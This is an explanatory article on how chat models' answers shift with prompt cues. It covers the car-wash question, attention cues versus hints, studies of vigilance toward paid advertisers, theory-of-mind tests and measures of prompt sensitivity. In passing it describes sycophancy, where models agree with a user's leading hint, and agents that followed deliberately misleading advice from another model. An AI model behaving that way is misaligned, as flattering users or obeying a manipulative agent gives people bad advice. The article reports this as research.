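# Sensitivity of chat models to steering prompts: why a model may respond well only when the user supplies the right cues

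## Chat models, prompts and the kinds of cue a user can give

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers messages in everyday language. Its answers depend on how the user words a request, often for the ordinary reason that different questions deserve different answers. But chat models also sometimes overlook something important in what a user has told them, then handle it well once the user adds a short remark pointing to it. Such a remark is a cue, which means anything a user adds to a prompt that could change how the model treats the rest of it. A model that answers well after a cue may have had the ability all along, or it may only be easy to sway. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of cue the user gave.

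### From base model to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers take a large collection of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A base model can produce fluent text but has no particular tendency to be useful. After a question it may produce an answer, a second question, or a forum reply mocking the question, because all of these follow questions in ordinary text.

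Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective body of material, turns the base model into a chat model. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate an assistant's good answers in example conversations. The model then generates its own answers, people or automated graders rate them, and training makes the kinds of answer that rate well more likely. The chat model still produces one token at a time, but helpful replies are now far more likely than the alternatives. Fine-tuning therefore strongly influences the default response, which is the answer a chat model gives when the prompt contains the request and its context but no added cue.

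After training, a chat model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, stresses that a model learns from a correction only if its developers train it again. A cue likewise works only within one conversation, so the next person who asks the same thing without it gets the default response.

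### The car-wash question

In February 2026 Kévin (@knowmadd), a user of the social network Mastodon, sent four chat assistants this message: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) identifies the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and reports that all four recommended walking. The post drew more than 900 comments on the technology forum Hacker News. Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported that 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" when given the same message once.

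Walking is the wrong answer because the user would arrive at the car wash without the car. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a conflict between a surface heuristic and an implicit constraint. The heuristic is the rule of thumb that short distances are for walking, which a conspicuous detail triggers. The constraint is the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash, which follows from the user's goal and what nearly everyone knows about car washes. Jo links the failure to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In Jo's account, part of that problem is that an artificial system has no principled way of determining which of the many unmentioned facts are relevant to an action.

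Some people who saw the exchange blamed the message for giving too little information. The message does not say where the car is, but the option of driving strongly implies that it is at home, since the user could not drive it to the car wash if it were already there. Danilevsky also told IBM that models have since learned the question from its circulation online, and a reader who tries it now may well get "drive". It remains a convenient example because it has only one goal, one distracting detail, one unstated requirement and two possible answers.

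### Prompts, sampling and log-probabilities

The prompt is all the text a chat model receives before it answers. It includes the user's latest message and any earlier messages and answers in the conversation. The company that runs a product usually also puts a system prompt before everything else. This contains standing instructions on matters such as the assistant's role, and the user generally does not see it. InterviewMate, an interview-coaching service that led to Jo's study, has a system prompt with a role description, a scheme for structuring answers, a profile of the user and material from a document search. The car-wash question asked in InterviewMate is therefore a different prompt from the "bare" question, which has the same words but no system prompt.

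The same prompt can also lead to different answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so an early draw can determine the rest of the answer. In Wunderlich's repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one answer starts from the short distance and ends in "walk", while another starts from where the car "needs to be" and ends in "drive".

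A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely token even more likely, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. If "walk" is nine times as likely as "drive" at temperature 1, it is about 23 times as likely at 0.7, and at zero the software always picks it. Jo ran the car-wash question at 0.7 because at zero each version of a prompt would tend to pass every time or fail every time, so the results might not show a change that made the right answer somewhat more likely.

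Researchers who can see the probabilities do not need to sample at all. Li and colleagues attach a fixed marker, "Final:", at the start of the model's answer and compute

s(x) = log p(WALK | x) − log p(DRIVE | x),

where x is the prompt and each term is a log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that word as the next thing in the text. For each word they add up the probability of its variant spellings in tokens, such as "walk" with and without a space in front. A positive score means a preference for walking, and the nine-to-one preference above corresponds to about +2.2. Since no text is generated, the same prompt always has the same score, and any variation across prompts comes from the prompts themselves. The price is some artificiality. The score captures the model's leaning at a point that the researchers imposed, which may differ from what it would recommend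 after several sentences of its own reasoning.

If a model answers "walk", and then "drive" after the user adds a sentence, the added sentence may not have caused the change. Only repeated samples or log-probabilities can separate the effect of a cue from random variation in sampling.

### Four ways to change the prompt

A user who got "walk" could change the message in any of these ways:

- Rewording it with the meaning kept: "My car needs a wash, and there is a place 50 meters from here that does it. Do I go on foot or drive?"
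- Adding an attention cue, which supplies no fact: "Before you answer, consider what the goal requires."
- Stating the missing fact: "The car has to be there to be washed."
- Hinting at the answer: "Wouldn't it be better to drive?"

Suppose that the answer changes to "drive", and does so reliably over many samples. What that suggests about the model is different each time.

A changed answer after a rewording suggests that the original answer depended on some surface feature of the text, because nothing relevant to the decision has changed. It is no reason to think that the model now understands the point. Rewording a question without changing its meaning takes care, though. Ending the message with "or take the car", for example, would mention the car as something to bring along, which might act as a cue. Some versions of the question give the distance as 100 meters and others as 100 feet.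 Jo, who used 100 meters, concedes that the longer distance may make driving slightly more natural. Changing the distance changes the facts of the question, even if the right answer stays the same.

The attention cue mentions neither the car's location nor driving, so a model that now answers correctly must have got the requirement from the user's stated goal and its stored knowledge. That would suggest that the model had what it needed but failed to use it by default. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a cue of this sort, a mild hint to check whether a plan is feasible, on a large set of similar problems. The model may also answer correctly because the cue works as a warning that the question is a trick, or because it pushes the model toward the more laborious option whatever the errand. Asking about a trip to buy coffee, where walking 50 meters is sensible,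 would help to expose such a push.

An attention cue, which tells a model in words what to attend to, is also the clearest example of a steering prompt. Activation steering, despite the similar name, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and leaves the prompt as it was. A researcher with access to the activations adds a list of numbers, called a vector, that shifts the model's behavior in some direction. A user at a chat window cannot do this, and a model that responds to such a vector would not necessarily respond to a written cue.

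If the user states the missing fact, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model could have supplied that fact itself, because a model that had learned nothing about how car washes work could still combine the new sentence with the question. The answer does show that the model can apply the requirement once it is in the text. If the model still answers "walk", the problem is in applying the fact, whether or not the model had learned it. To test whether it had, one can ask separately, without the distracting errand, whether a car wash can clean a car that is parked somewhere else. Wu and colleagues include both conditions, an explicit statement of the problem and a knowledge question without the original context.

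A change after a hint at the answer is the weakest evidence of the four. Chat models tend to go along with what the user appears to believe, which researchers call sycophancy, and agreement alone can produce "drive" here. Jo's study follows up wrong answers with a hint of this kind, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Jo admits that the question is leading and suggests "Are you sure?" as more neutral. Even that is not fully neutral, since people seldom ask it about an answer they like. A better check is to hint in the wrong direction as well, because a model that moves to "drive" after one hint and back to "walk" after the opposite one is following the user.

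### Where attention ends and information begins

Researchers disagree about the border between directing attention and supplying a fact. Jo tested a prompt based on STAR, a job-interview preparation scheme, that makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Jo argues that the scheme "does not give the model new information" and only makes it write down what it already has. Once the answer contains a line such as "get your car to the car wash", every later token also depends on that line, and the model can easily go on to "drive".

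Li and colleagues are stricter. One of their prompts asks the model to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place in the question were absent. Although this prompt names no car and states no requirement, they call it "oracle-like" and keep it apart from their main set of prompts because it presupposes the contrast they want to measure. Whoever wrote it already knew that the answer depends on whether something is present.

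The main question is whether telling a model where to look counts as giving it information. The cues "think step by step", "consider what the goal requires", "consider where the car needs to be" and "the car has to be there" leave the model progressively less to work out. Only the last states the fact, but the third already leaves hardly anything to find. A reasonable test is whether a user could have written the cue without knowing the answer. "Consider what the goal requires" passes because it would suit almost any request for advice, but "consider where the car needs to be" fails.

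Stating a fact can give away the answer just as easily. A benchmark by Li and colleagues includes an "explicit" version of the car-wash question, in which the car is parked at home and the user asks how to get it to the car wash. This changes the question, as they point out, and it also rules out walking.

### Rewording sensitivity, steerability and cue dependence

Rewording sensitivity, which most papers call prompt sensitivity, is how much a model's answers change when someone rephrases or reformats a prompt but keeps its meaning. It is a fault because two people who ask the same thing in different words should get the same advice. Steerability, which users want, is how well a prompt's content can move a model's output to a requested target. Someone who asks for a shorter answer, or for the case against a plan, should get what they asked for.

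Both involve answers that change with the prompt, so counting the changes cannot distinguish them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, therefore measure the direction of changes as well as their frequency. In one task, a model judges whether one sentence supports a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model judges each pair under a neutral prompt and under prompts that emphasize support, contradiction or uncertainty. They measure frequency as the share of pairs that receive different labels under at least two of the prompts. They measure direction by comparing each emphasis with the neutral prompt, for example by subtracting the rate of "contradiction" answers under the neutral prompt from the rate under the contradiction prompt. A model that switches labels haphazardly could score high on frequency and near zero on direction.

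A model that answers "contradiction" more often will catch more of the real contradictions but also raise more false alarms, so the change is not necessarily an improvement. This is one reason Kim and colleagues track how often the model gives each label, as well as the share of true cases it finds.

A third property is cue dependence, which means that a model answers well with a cue and badly without it, even though the context already contained the information it needed. The fault is in the default response, since the model reacts to the cue as one would hope. Cue dependence requires some steerability, because a model that ignored the cue would stay wrong. Suppose a model correctly recommends driving to the car wash in one sample out of twenty under each of six phrasings, and in nineteen out of twenty once the user adds "consider what the goal requires". The model shows no rewording sensitivity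 on this question, because it is equally wrong under every phrasing, and it responds to the cue almost perfectly, but a user who does not think to add the cue gets bad advice nearly every time.

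## When chat models miss the context until they are told to look for it

Suppose two people recommend the same credit card in the same words. One is a close friend with nothing to gain, and the other is a stranger who earns $1,000 from each sign-up. Most people would give the friend's advice more weight. Psychologists call this sensitivity to a speaker's motives motivational vigilance. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat models have it. (This study is separate from the car wash study, which also has a first author named Wu.) The models sensibly discounted advice from people who stood to gain when the question made that interest obvious. They almost stopped doing so on real advertisements, but adding one sentence to the prompt partly restored the ability.

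### Advice and spied answers

In the first experiment, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue circles than yellow there are. Player 1 gets easy pictures. Player 2 gets harder pictures with the same answers, makes a guess, then receives a number from Player 1 and may revise. The number is either advice that Player 1 chose to send or Player 1's real guess, which Player 2 has spied on. A vigilant player should move further toward a spied guess than toward advice, because Player 1 had no chance to falsify the guess.

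GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did this when copies of the same model played both roles. They also moved further when the two players shared the winnings than when the players competed. People behave similarly but move only about a third of the way toward either number. When the models wrote out their reasoning before revising, they moved much further toward both advice and spied answers, over 60 percent of the way in three of four conditions.

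This shows that the models can treat deliberate advice differently from a number that nobody meant them to see. But Wu and colleagues told both players that the advice need not be honest, so the models did not have to come up with that possibility on their own.

### Recommenders with something to gain

The second experiment varies how much an adviser cares about the listener and how much the adviser stands to gain. In one version, a romantic partner, close friend, neighbor or stranger recommends a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, which makes 16 combinations. Two other versions use doctors who take payments from a drug company and real estate agents who work on commission. For each combination, the model rates the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it also rates how much the adviser cares about the listener and how much the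 bonus would matter to the adviser.

To work out how far the ratings ought to move, the researchers used a mathematical model of a rational listener that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths had developed for people. It starts with the speaker, whose reward mixes two interests:

R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

Here a is something the listener might do, such as getting the card. R_L(a) is what that action is worth to the listener, and R_S(a) is what it is worth to the speaker. The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 for someone wholly selfish to 1 for someone wholly altruistic. The speaker assumes that the listener will take any statement at face value, and favors statements that lead to a high joint reward:

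P_S(u) ∝ exp(β Σ_a R_joint(a) π_L(a | u))

In this formula u is a statement, π_L(a | u) is the probability that a literal-minded listener responds to it with action a, and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the more rewarding statement. The vigilant listener then reasons backward, by Bayes' rule, from the statement to the quality of the option:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) P(R_S) P(R_L) P(λ)

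The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's gain, the option's quality and the speaker's benevolence. If the listener is uncertain about the gain or the benevolence, the listener averages over the possibilities.

As a made-up example, suppose the card is equally likely to be good (worth +1 to the listener) or bad (worth −1), the bonus is worth 1 to the speaker, and β is 2. The speaker either recommends the card or keeps quiet, in which case nobody gains or loses. A friend with λ = 0.9 will recommend a good card 88 percent of the time and a bad one 17 percent of the time, so the recommendation raises the chance that the card is good from 50 to 84 percent. A stranger with λ = 0.1 recommends good cards just as often but bad ones 83 percent of the time, so the stranger's recommendation raises that chance only to 51 percent. If the bonus were ten times larger, even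 the friend's recommendation would raise it only to 64 percent.

Wu and colleagues fitted this formula to each chat model's own ratings of the advisers and their bonuses to predict a quality rating for every combination. They calculated the correlation between these predictions and the model's actual quality ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A high correlation therefore means that the model's rating of the offer follows from its own rating of the adviser.

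The leading non-reasoning models did well, with 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their ratings agreed even more closely with those of human participants, at 0.92 to 0.94. Small open models ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did worse than one might expect, with o1 and o3-mini at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's figure is an average of 0.79, when the prompt cast the model as the person receiving the recommendation, and −0.14, when it had an assistant's usual role of helping a user who had received it.

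### Three hundred YouTube sponsorships

For the third experiment, the researchers collected 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. They had GPT-4o replace every brand and product name with a generic description, so that models could not rely on what they had learned about the products in training. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then read the video's title, the channel's name and description, and the transcript of the segment, and rated the product. They separately rated how valuable the deal was to the YouTuber and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. Each model did this under four conditions, with and without written reasoning, and with either the model or the user as the viewer.

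Across these 12 combinations, the correlation with the rational listener ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The models' judgments of the YouTubers had almost no effect on their judgments of what the YouTubers were selling.

The researchers suspected that the rest of the text was distracting the models from the speaker's motives, so they added a sentence to the end of the prompts asking the model to consider why the channel is recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives." This sentence is a steering prompt in the strict sense because it contains no facts about the video, the channel or the product, and a user could write it without having an opinion of the product. All 12 correlations rose, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest increase, from −0.006 to 0.312, occurred when GPT-4o answered a user directly, without written reasoning.

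The researchers also tried two other cues with GPT-4o. In one, they asked what the speaker is trying to achieve and what the speaker's "likely goals or interests" are. In the other, they asked whether the recommendation might be biased and what motivations or incentives could be shaping it.

| GPT-4o's task | No cue | Intentions and incentives | Speaker's goals | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
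| Reasoning, model is watching | 0.024 | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| Reasoning, user is watching | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.101 |
| Direct answer, model is watching | 0.121 | 0.234 | −0.018 | 0.090 |
| Direct answer, user is watching | −0.006 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.232 |

The original sentence usually did best, but the ranking is uncertain. With 300 ads, chance can move a correlation by about 0.11 in either direction, and the question about goals did better in one row. In the last row, asking about a speaker's goals and asking about their intentions gave very different results, even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing to a human reader. One had no effect, and the other produced the best result in the study. So a user who thought to ask about the YouTuber's motives could still have chosen words that didn't help.

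### How much the sentence recovered

Even the best result is a modest recovery. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common. For GPT-4o, that share was about 83 percent with the credit cards, doctors and agents, but about 10 percent in its best condition with the ads. Llama 3.3-70B did nearly as well as GPT-4o in the controlled task, but its correlation never rose above 0.152 with the ads.

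Mentioning incentives would not have improved the correlation if it had only made the models equally suspicious of everything. Taking 20 points off every product's rating, for example, would leave the correlation unchanged. Some ratings must therefore have changed relative to others, but the published correlations do not show which ones. Wu and colleagues added the sentence to all three rating questions, so it could have changed the ratings of the YouTubers, and with them the benchmark, as well as the ratings of the products.

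The measure also doesn't show whether the ratings are right, since nobody checked how good the products were. A model could overrate every product by 30 points, or consistently trust the wrong channels, and still score 1, because the benchmark uses the model's own trust ratings without checking them. The question about trust also leaves out the transcript. If a YouTuber mentions the product's drawbacks during the segment, a sensible reader might well trust the recommendation more, but the benchmark can't account for this.

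A low correlation before the cue could have causes other than the model overlooking the motives. The credit-card question names the adviser and the bonus immediately before it asks for the rating, and the model rates all 16 combinations in one conversation, so the contrasts are hard to miss, whereas the ads come one at a time. All the ads are also paid sponsorships, so the speakers' motives probably vary much less than they do between a partner with no bonus and a stranger with $1,000 at stake, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Ads also describe products, and a model that bases its rating on the description is not necessarily being careless. The researchers suggest that the models may have been using information that the rational model leaves out. Still, the steering sentence raised the correlation without changing anything about the ads, which suggests that inattention is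 at least part of the explanation.

The effect of transcript length also supports the idea that extra text distracts the model. With the steering sentence, GPT-4o's direct ratings as the viewer had a correlation of 0.386 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and −0.001 for the longest, and most of the other comparisons went the same way. This evidence is rough, because each quarter contains only about 75 ads and six of the 24 correlations are within a computer's rounding error of zero. Real ratings almost never produce such values, so they may point to a problem with the fitting. Longer transcripts also tend to contain more information about the product, which may partly explain the effect of length.

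### Newer models and bad advice

The models in the ad experiment date from 2024. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested vigilance in six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They did not use sponsored videos, so we don't know how much the steering sentence would matter with such videos today. Their models worked as agents, taking actions to find a safe download among real websites that included sources of viruses, to pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or to choose which of four proposed code changes to accept. At every step, the models received a suggestion from GPT-5, which the researchers had instructed either to help or to mislead.

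Without advice, the agents' success rate averaged about 71 percent. Good advice raised it to 91 percent, and bad advice cut it to about 31 percent. The researchers then asked the agents to rate the suggested actions from −1 (defeats the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The agents had therefore followed much of the bad advice even though they could usually tell it from good advice when asked. Because these are averages, the agents may still have rated some of the bad suggestions they followed highly. The set of tasks is also small, with 4 in web navigation and 10 in each of the other areas.

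Robinson and colleagues also tried adding a cue to the system prompt, which warned that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and told the agent to follow it only if it believed the advice was correct. The cue raised the success rate by 18.1 points when the advice was bad, but lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was good, to near the rate without advice. So the cue mostly made the agents pay less attention to the adviser. If good and bad advice were equally common, the net gain would be little more than one point. An evaluation that used only misleading advisers would have made the cue look like a clear success.

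A more elaborate method did better. The system uses separate queries, which never show the deciding model the adviser's argument, to identify the suggested action, have the model estimate that action's value, and ask what the model would do without advice. After each valuation, a formula updates a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness and uses it to choose between the two actions. This gained 36.4 points when the advice was bad and lost 17.2 when it was good. In effect, the system asks for the model's judgment at every step, so nobody has to remember to ask.

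### What Lisa knew about the curtains

An older experiment found a different reason why a model's default response can differ from what it could say when asked another way. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and know. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except the one on faux pas.

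In one of the stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The final question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, since a friend who knew would hardly have said that. GPT-4 recognized that the remark was hurtful but usually replied that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349 responses, only two stated that the speaker did know.

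The researchers considered three possibilities. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might generate the right explanation along with several others but be unable to rank them. Or it might rate Lisa's ignorance as the most likely explanation but not commit to it. To test these possibilities, they asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she did not. It answered correctly every time, which fits only the third possibility.

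The speaker never knows in the faux pas stories, so a model could get full marks by always answering "didn't know", without using the story. This possibility was hard to dismiss because LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, had beaten people on the test. To test this, the researchers wrote three versions of six new stories. The remark suggested that the speaker did not know in the faux pas version, suggested that the speaker did know in the knowledge-implied version, and gave no indication in the neutral version. GPT-4's answers changed with the stories, as people's did. It was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version, compared with 6 for the faux pas version and 17 for the knowledge-implied version. LLaMA2-70B's perfect score came largely from a bias toward assuming that the speaker didn't know. It answered the neutral and knowledge-implied versions in much the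 same way, and it said that somebody had made an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

The new question directed GPT-4's attention and also changed what counted as an answer. Because the story doesn't specify whether Lisa knew, "It is unclear" is a defensible reply to "Did Lisa know?", but it is a poor reply to a question about which is more likely. GPT-4 had evidently drawn the inference, but the original question allowed it to answer without stating it. With the YouTube ads, by contrast, the models gave a definite rating with or without the cue, and the cue affected what they based it on.

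Later scores on faux pas tests depend a good deal on how researchers ask and mark the questions. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) found GPT-4 close to human accuracy on the adult version of the test, based on answers collected in November 2023. They recorded expressions of doubt separately from correctness and found them in up to 42 percent of responses. They designed their prompts to discourage vague answers because the models in a pilot kept offering several possibilities at once. The near-human score therefore already includes the effect of a cue. In *UniToMBench* (2025), GPT-4o got 64.8 percent of faux pas items right by default and 70.7 percent with a method that has the model take a character's perspective, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini dropped from 73.8 to 65 percent.

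More recent models do well on broad tests of social judgment. *NICE* (2026) compares answers with experts' rankings and puts GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human average overall, although people still do better on communication. A model can score well on such tests and still use that judgment poorly, as a set of very short stories shows.

### Mary and the moldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on two-sentence stories. In one, the chips in a can of Pringles have gone moldy, and Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and the test uses the 1,147 that three human reviewers approved in every respect. Users ask chat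 models similar questions about colleagues and relatives.

Leading models nearly always answer the first question correctly and then fail to apply the answer. In results the researchers added later, GPT-5 scored 98.5 percent on the character's awareness, 64.4 percent on the next action, and 40.0 percent on whether the action was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o scored 15.3 percent on reasonableness, which is far enough below chance to mean that it consistently judges the character by what the reader knows.

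The researchers tried three ways of helping the model. They put the question about awareness and the model's own answer in the prompt, added a general instruction to consider the mental states of everyone involved, or asked the model to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of next actions each model predicted correctly.

| Model | No help | Reminder of own answer | General instruction | Step by step |
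|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 68.9 | 77.2 |

The general instruction, an attention cue that a user could write for almost any question about people, hardly helped. Written reasoning was unreliable, because a model can reason at length about the wrong thing. In one story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, thinking step by step, said the neighbor would keep away and call animal control, even though the neighbor couldn't see the snake.

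Only the reminder made a large difference. It stated the decisive fact, which would normally count as giving the model information, but the fact came from the model's own earlier answer. The researchers contributed the knowledge of which question to ask. Even with the reminder, models did not always judge correctly whether the action was reasonable. On that task, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 24.9 to 84.1 percent but Llama 3.1-405B only from 10.0 to 25.8 percent.

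Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on smaller open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in predicting behavior from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. Showing the model a related question with its correct answer raised it to 66.0 percent, but lowered its accuracy in judging reasonableness from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. Help with one use of an inference can therefore harm another. Gu and colleagues had measured 38.5 percent for the same model on the same kind of question without help, which suggests that the testing method alone can account for a difference of several points.

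Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery does not prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) supports this warning. In its experiments, the actions that GPT-4o predicted from people's mental states did not fit the mental states that it inferred from people's actions. GPT-4o may have learned to answer the two kinds of question more or less separately. If so, a reminder would work by giving the model the answer to one kind of question while it answers the other, and the model need not have registered Mary's ignorance when it first predicted that she would report the mold. The model's answers alone cannot settle this, so some researchers look for the missing inference in its activations.

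## How sensitivity to rewording is measured

The "intentions" and "goals" cues in the YouTube experiment may have produced different results because of their phrasing, not because of what they direct the model to consider. Judging a cue therefore requires knowing how sensitive the model is to rewording. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this sensitivity, and they can give completely different results for the same set of answers, because some compare accuracy over a whole test and others compare single answers or the probabilities behind them.

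### Prompts with the same meaning

Every measure starts with a set of prompts that make the same request in different words. Writing them by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it, and the results need checking. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) used language models to write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One question is about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and one rewording replaces "city" with "geographical location". Llama 3.1 answered one version with "Khartoum" and the other with "Sudan's confluence", and only "Khartoum" counts as correct. But a location need not be a city, so the two versions are arguably different questions.

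*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change to a prompt as preserving its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or split or merged words against this rule and found five that failed. In those five, the change had damaged something critical, such as the phrase "greater than".

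In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) manually checked about 5,000 machine-written paraphrases of task instructions. They rejected 10 percent for one benchmark and 16 percent for another, but keeping the rejected paraphrases hardly changed the model rankings. A few bad paraphrases can distort a measure that depends on the single worst prompt more than an average over hundreds, where they make little difference.

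### Five errands in four wordings

Suppose a chat model gets five questions like the one about the car wash. Each names an errand 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive, and each comes in four wordings, A to D. The temperature is zero, so the model has one fixed answer to each of the 20 prompts. These results are invented:

| Errand | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
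| Buy a coffee | walk | right | right | right | right |
| Post a letter | walk | right | right | right | wrong |
| Have new tires fitted | drive | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Have the car inspected | drive | wrong | right | right | right |
| Wash the car | drive | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model scores 60 percent under every wording, but for three of the five errands, whether the user gets good advice depends on the wording. The simplest measure of this is the share of questions that the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others, here 60 percent. This measure is easy to understand but crude. It counts a question the model gets wrong under one wording in a hundred the same as one it gets wrong under half of them, and it never falls as researchers add wordings.

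### The best and the worst prompt

The most common measure compares total scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define the spread as

spread = max_i m(p_i, D) − min_i m(p_i, D),

where m(p_i, D) is the model's score, usually its accuracy, on the test D with prompt p_i. They study formatting only, for example whether a prompt has "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", or whether a list uses letters or Roman numerals. A set of rules generates formats that a person might plausibly have chosen, and there can easily be hundreds of them.

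Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions would take 800,000 answers. The FormatSpread algorithm needs far fewer. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and its uncertainty. In each round, it uses these estimates to draw a plausible accuracy at random for every format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates its estimate. Poor formats soon stop getting questions. Half of the answers are used to find the best format this way, and the other half to find the worst by testing the format with the lowest draw instead. With 5 percent of the 800,000 answers, the estimated spread between the best and worst formats' accuracy comes within two percentage points of the true one.

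FormatSpread requires correct answers to score against but no access to the model's probabilities, so it also works on commercial models. In the errands example, however, the spread is zero. Spread also depends on how many formats are tried, so spreads from studies that tried different numbers are not comparable. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least five points in about 17 percent of their tasks.

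Chance also inflates the spread. If a model had a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly in any format, ten formats tested on 100 questions each would still show a spread of about 15 points on average. The spread also doesn't show whether rewording helped or hurt. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1-70B, its best and worst average scores differed by about two points, but only because every kind of paraphrase had helped. They therefore also report the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant.

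### Standard deviation over prompts

The standard deviation uses all the scores instead of two:

σ = √[(1/n) Σ_i (a_i − ā)²]

Here a_i is the accuracy under prompt i, ā is the average over all n prompts, and σ is roughly the typical distance of a score from that average. Suppose one model scores 80 percent under nine prompts and 30 percent under a tenth, and another scores 80 percent under five prompts and 30 percent under the other five. Both have a spread of 50 points, but the standard deviation is 15 points for the first model and 25 for the second. A user who picks a wording without much thought is much less likely to get the low score with the first model.

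Mizrahi and colleagues use the standard deviation to check whether a benchmark's official instruction is typical. They take the model's score with that instruction, subtract its average score over all paraphrases, and divide by the standard deviation. With the official instruction, Alpaca-13B, an early open chat model, scored more than one standard deviation above its average in 7 of 10 language tasks. On those tasks, a published score based on the official instruction would overstate how well the model does with a typical paraphrase.

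Like spread, the standard deviation requires known correct answers and is zero for the five errands. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others before either measure is calculated.

### Rank correlation between prompts

Someone choosing between models may care more about how they rank than about their scores. A rewording that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but rewordings often affect models differently. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

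They measure agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that psychologists use to see whether several judges rank contestants alike. Here the m wordings are the judges and the n models are the contestants:

W = 12 Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

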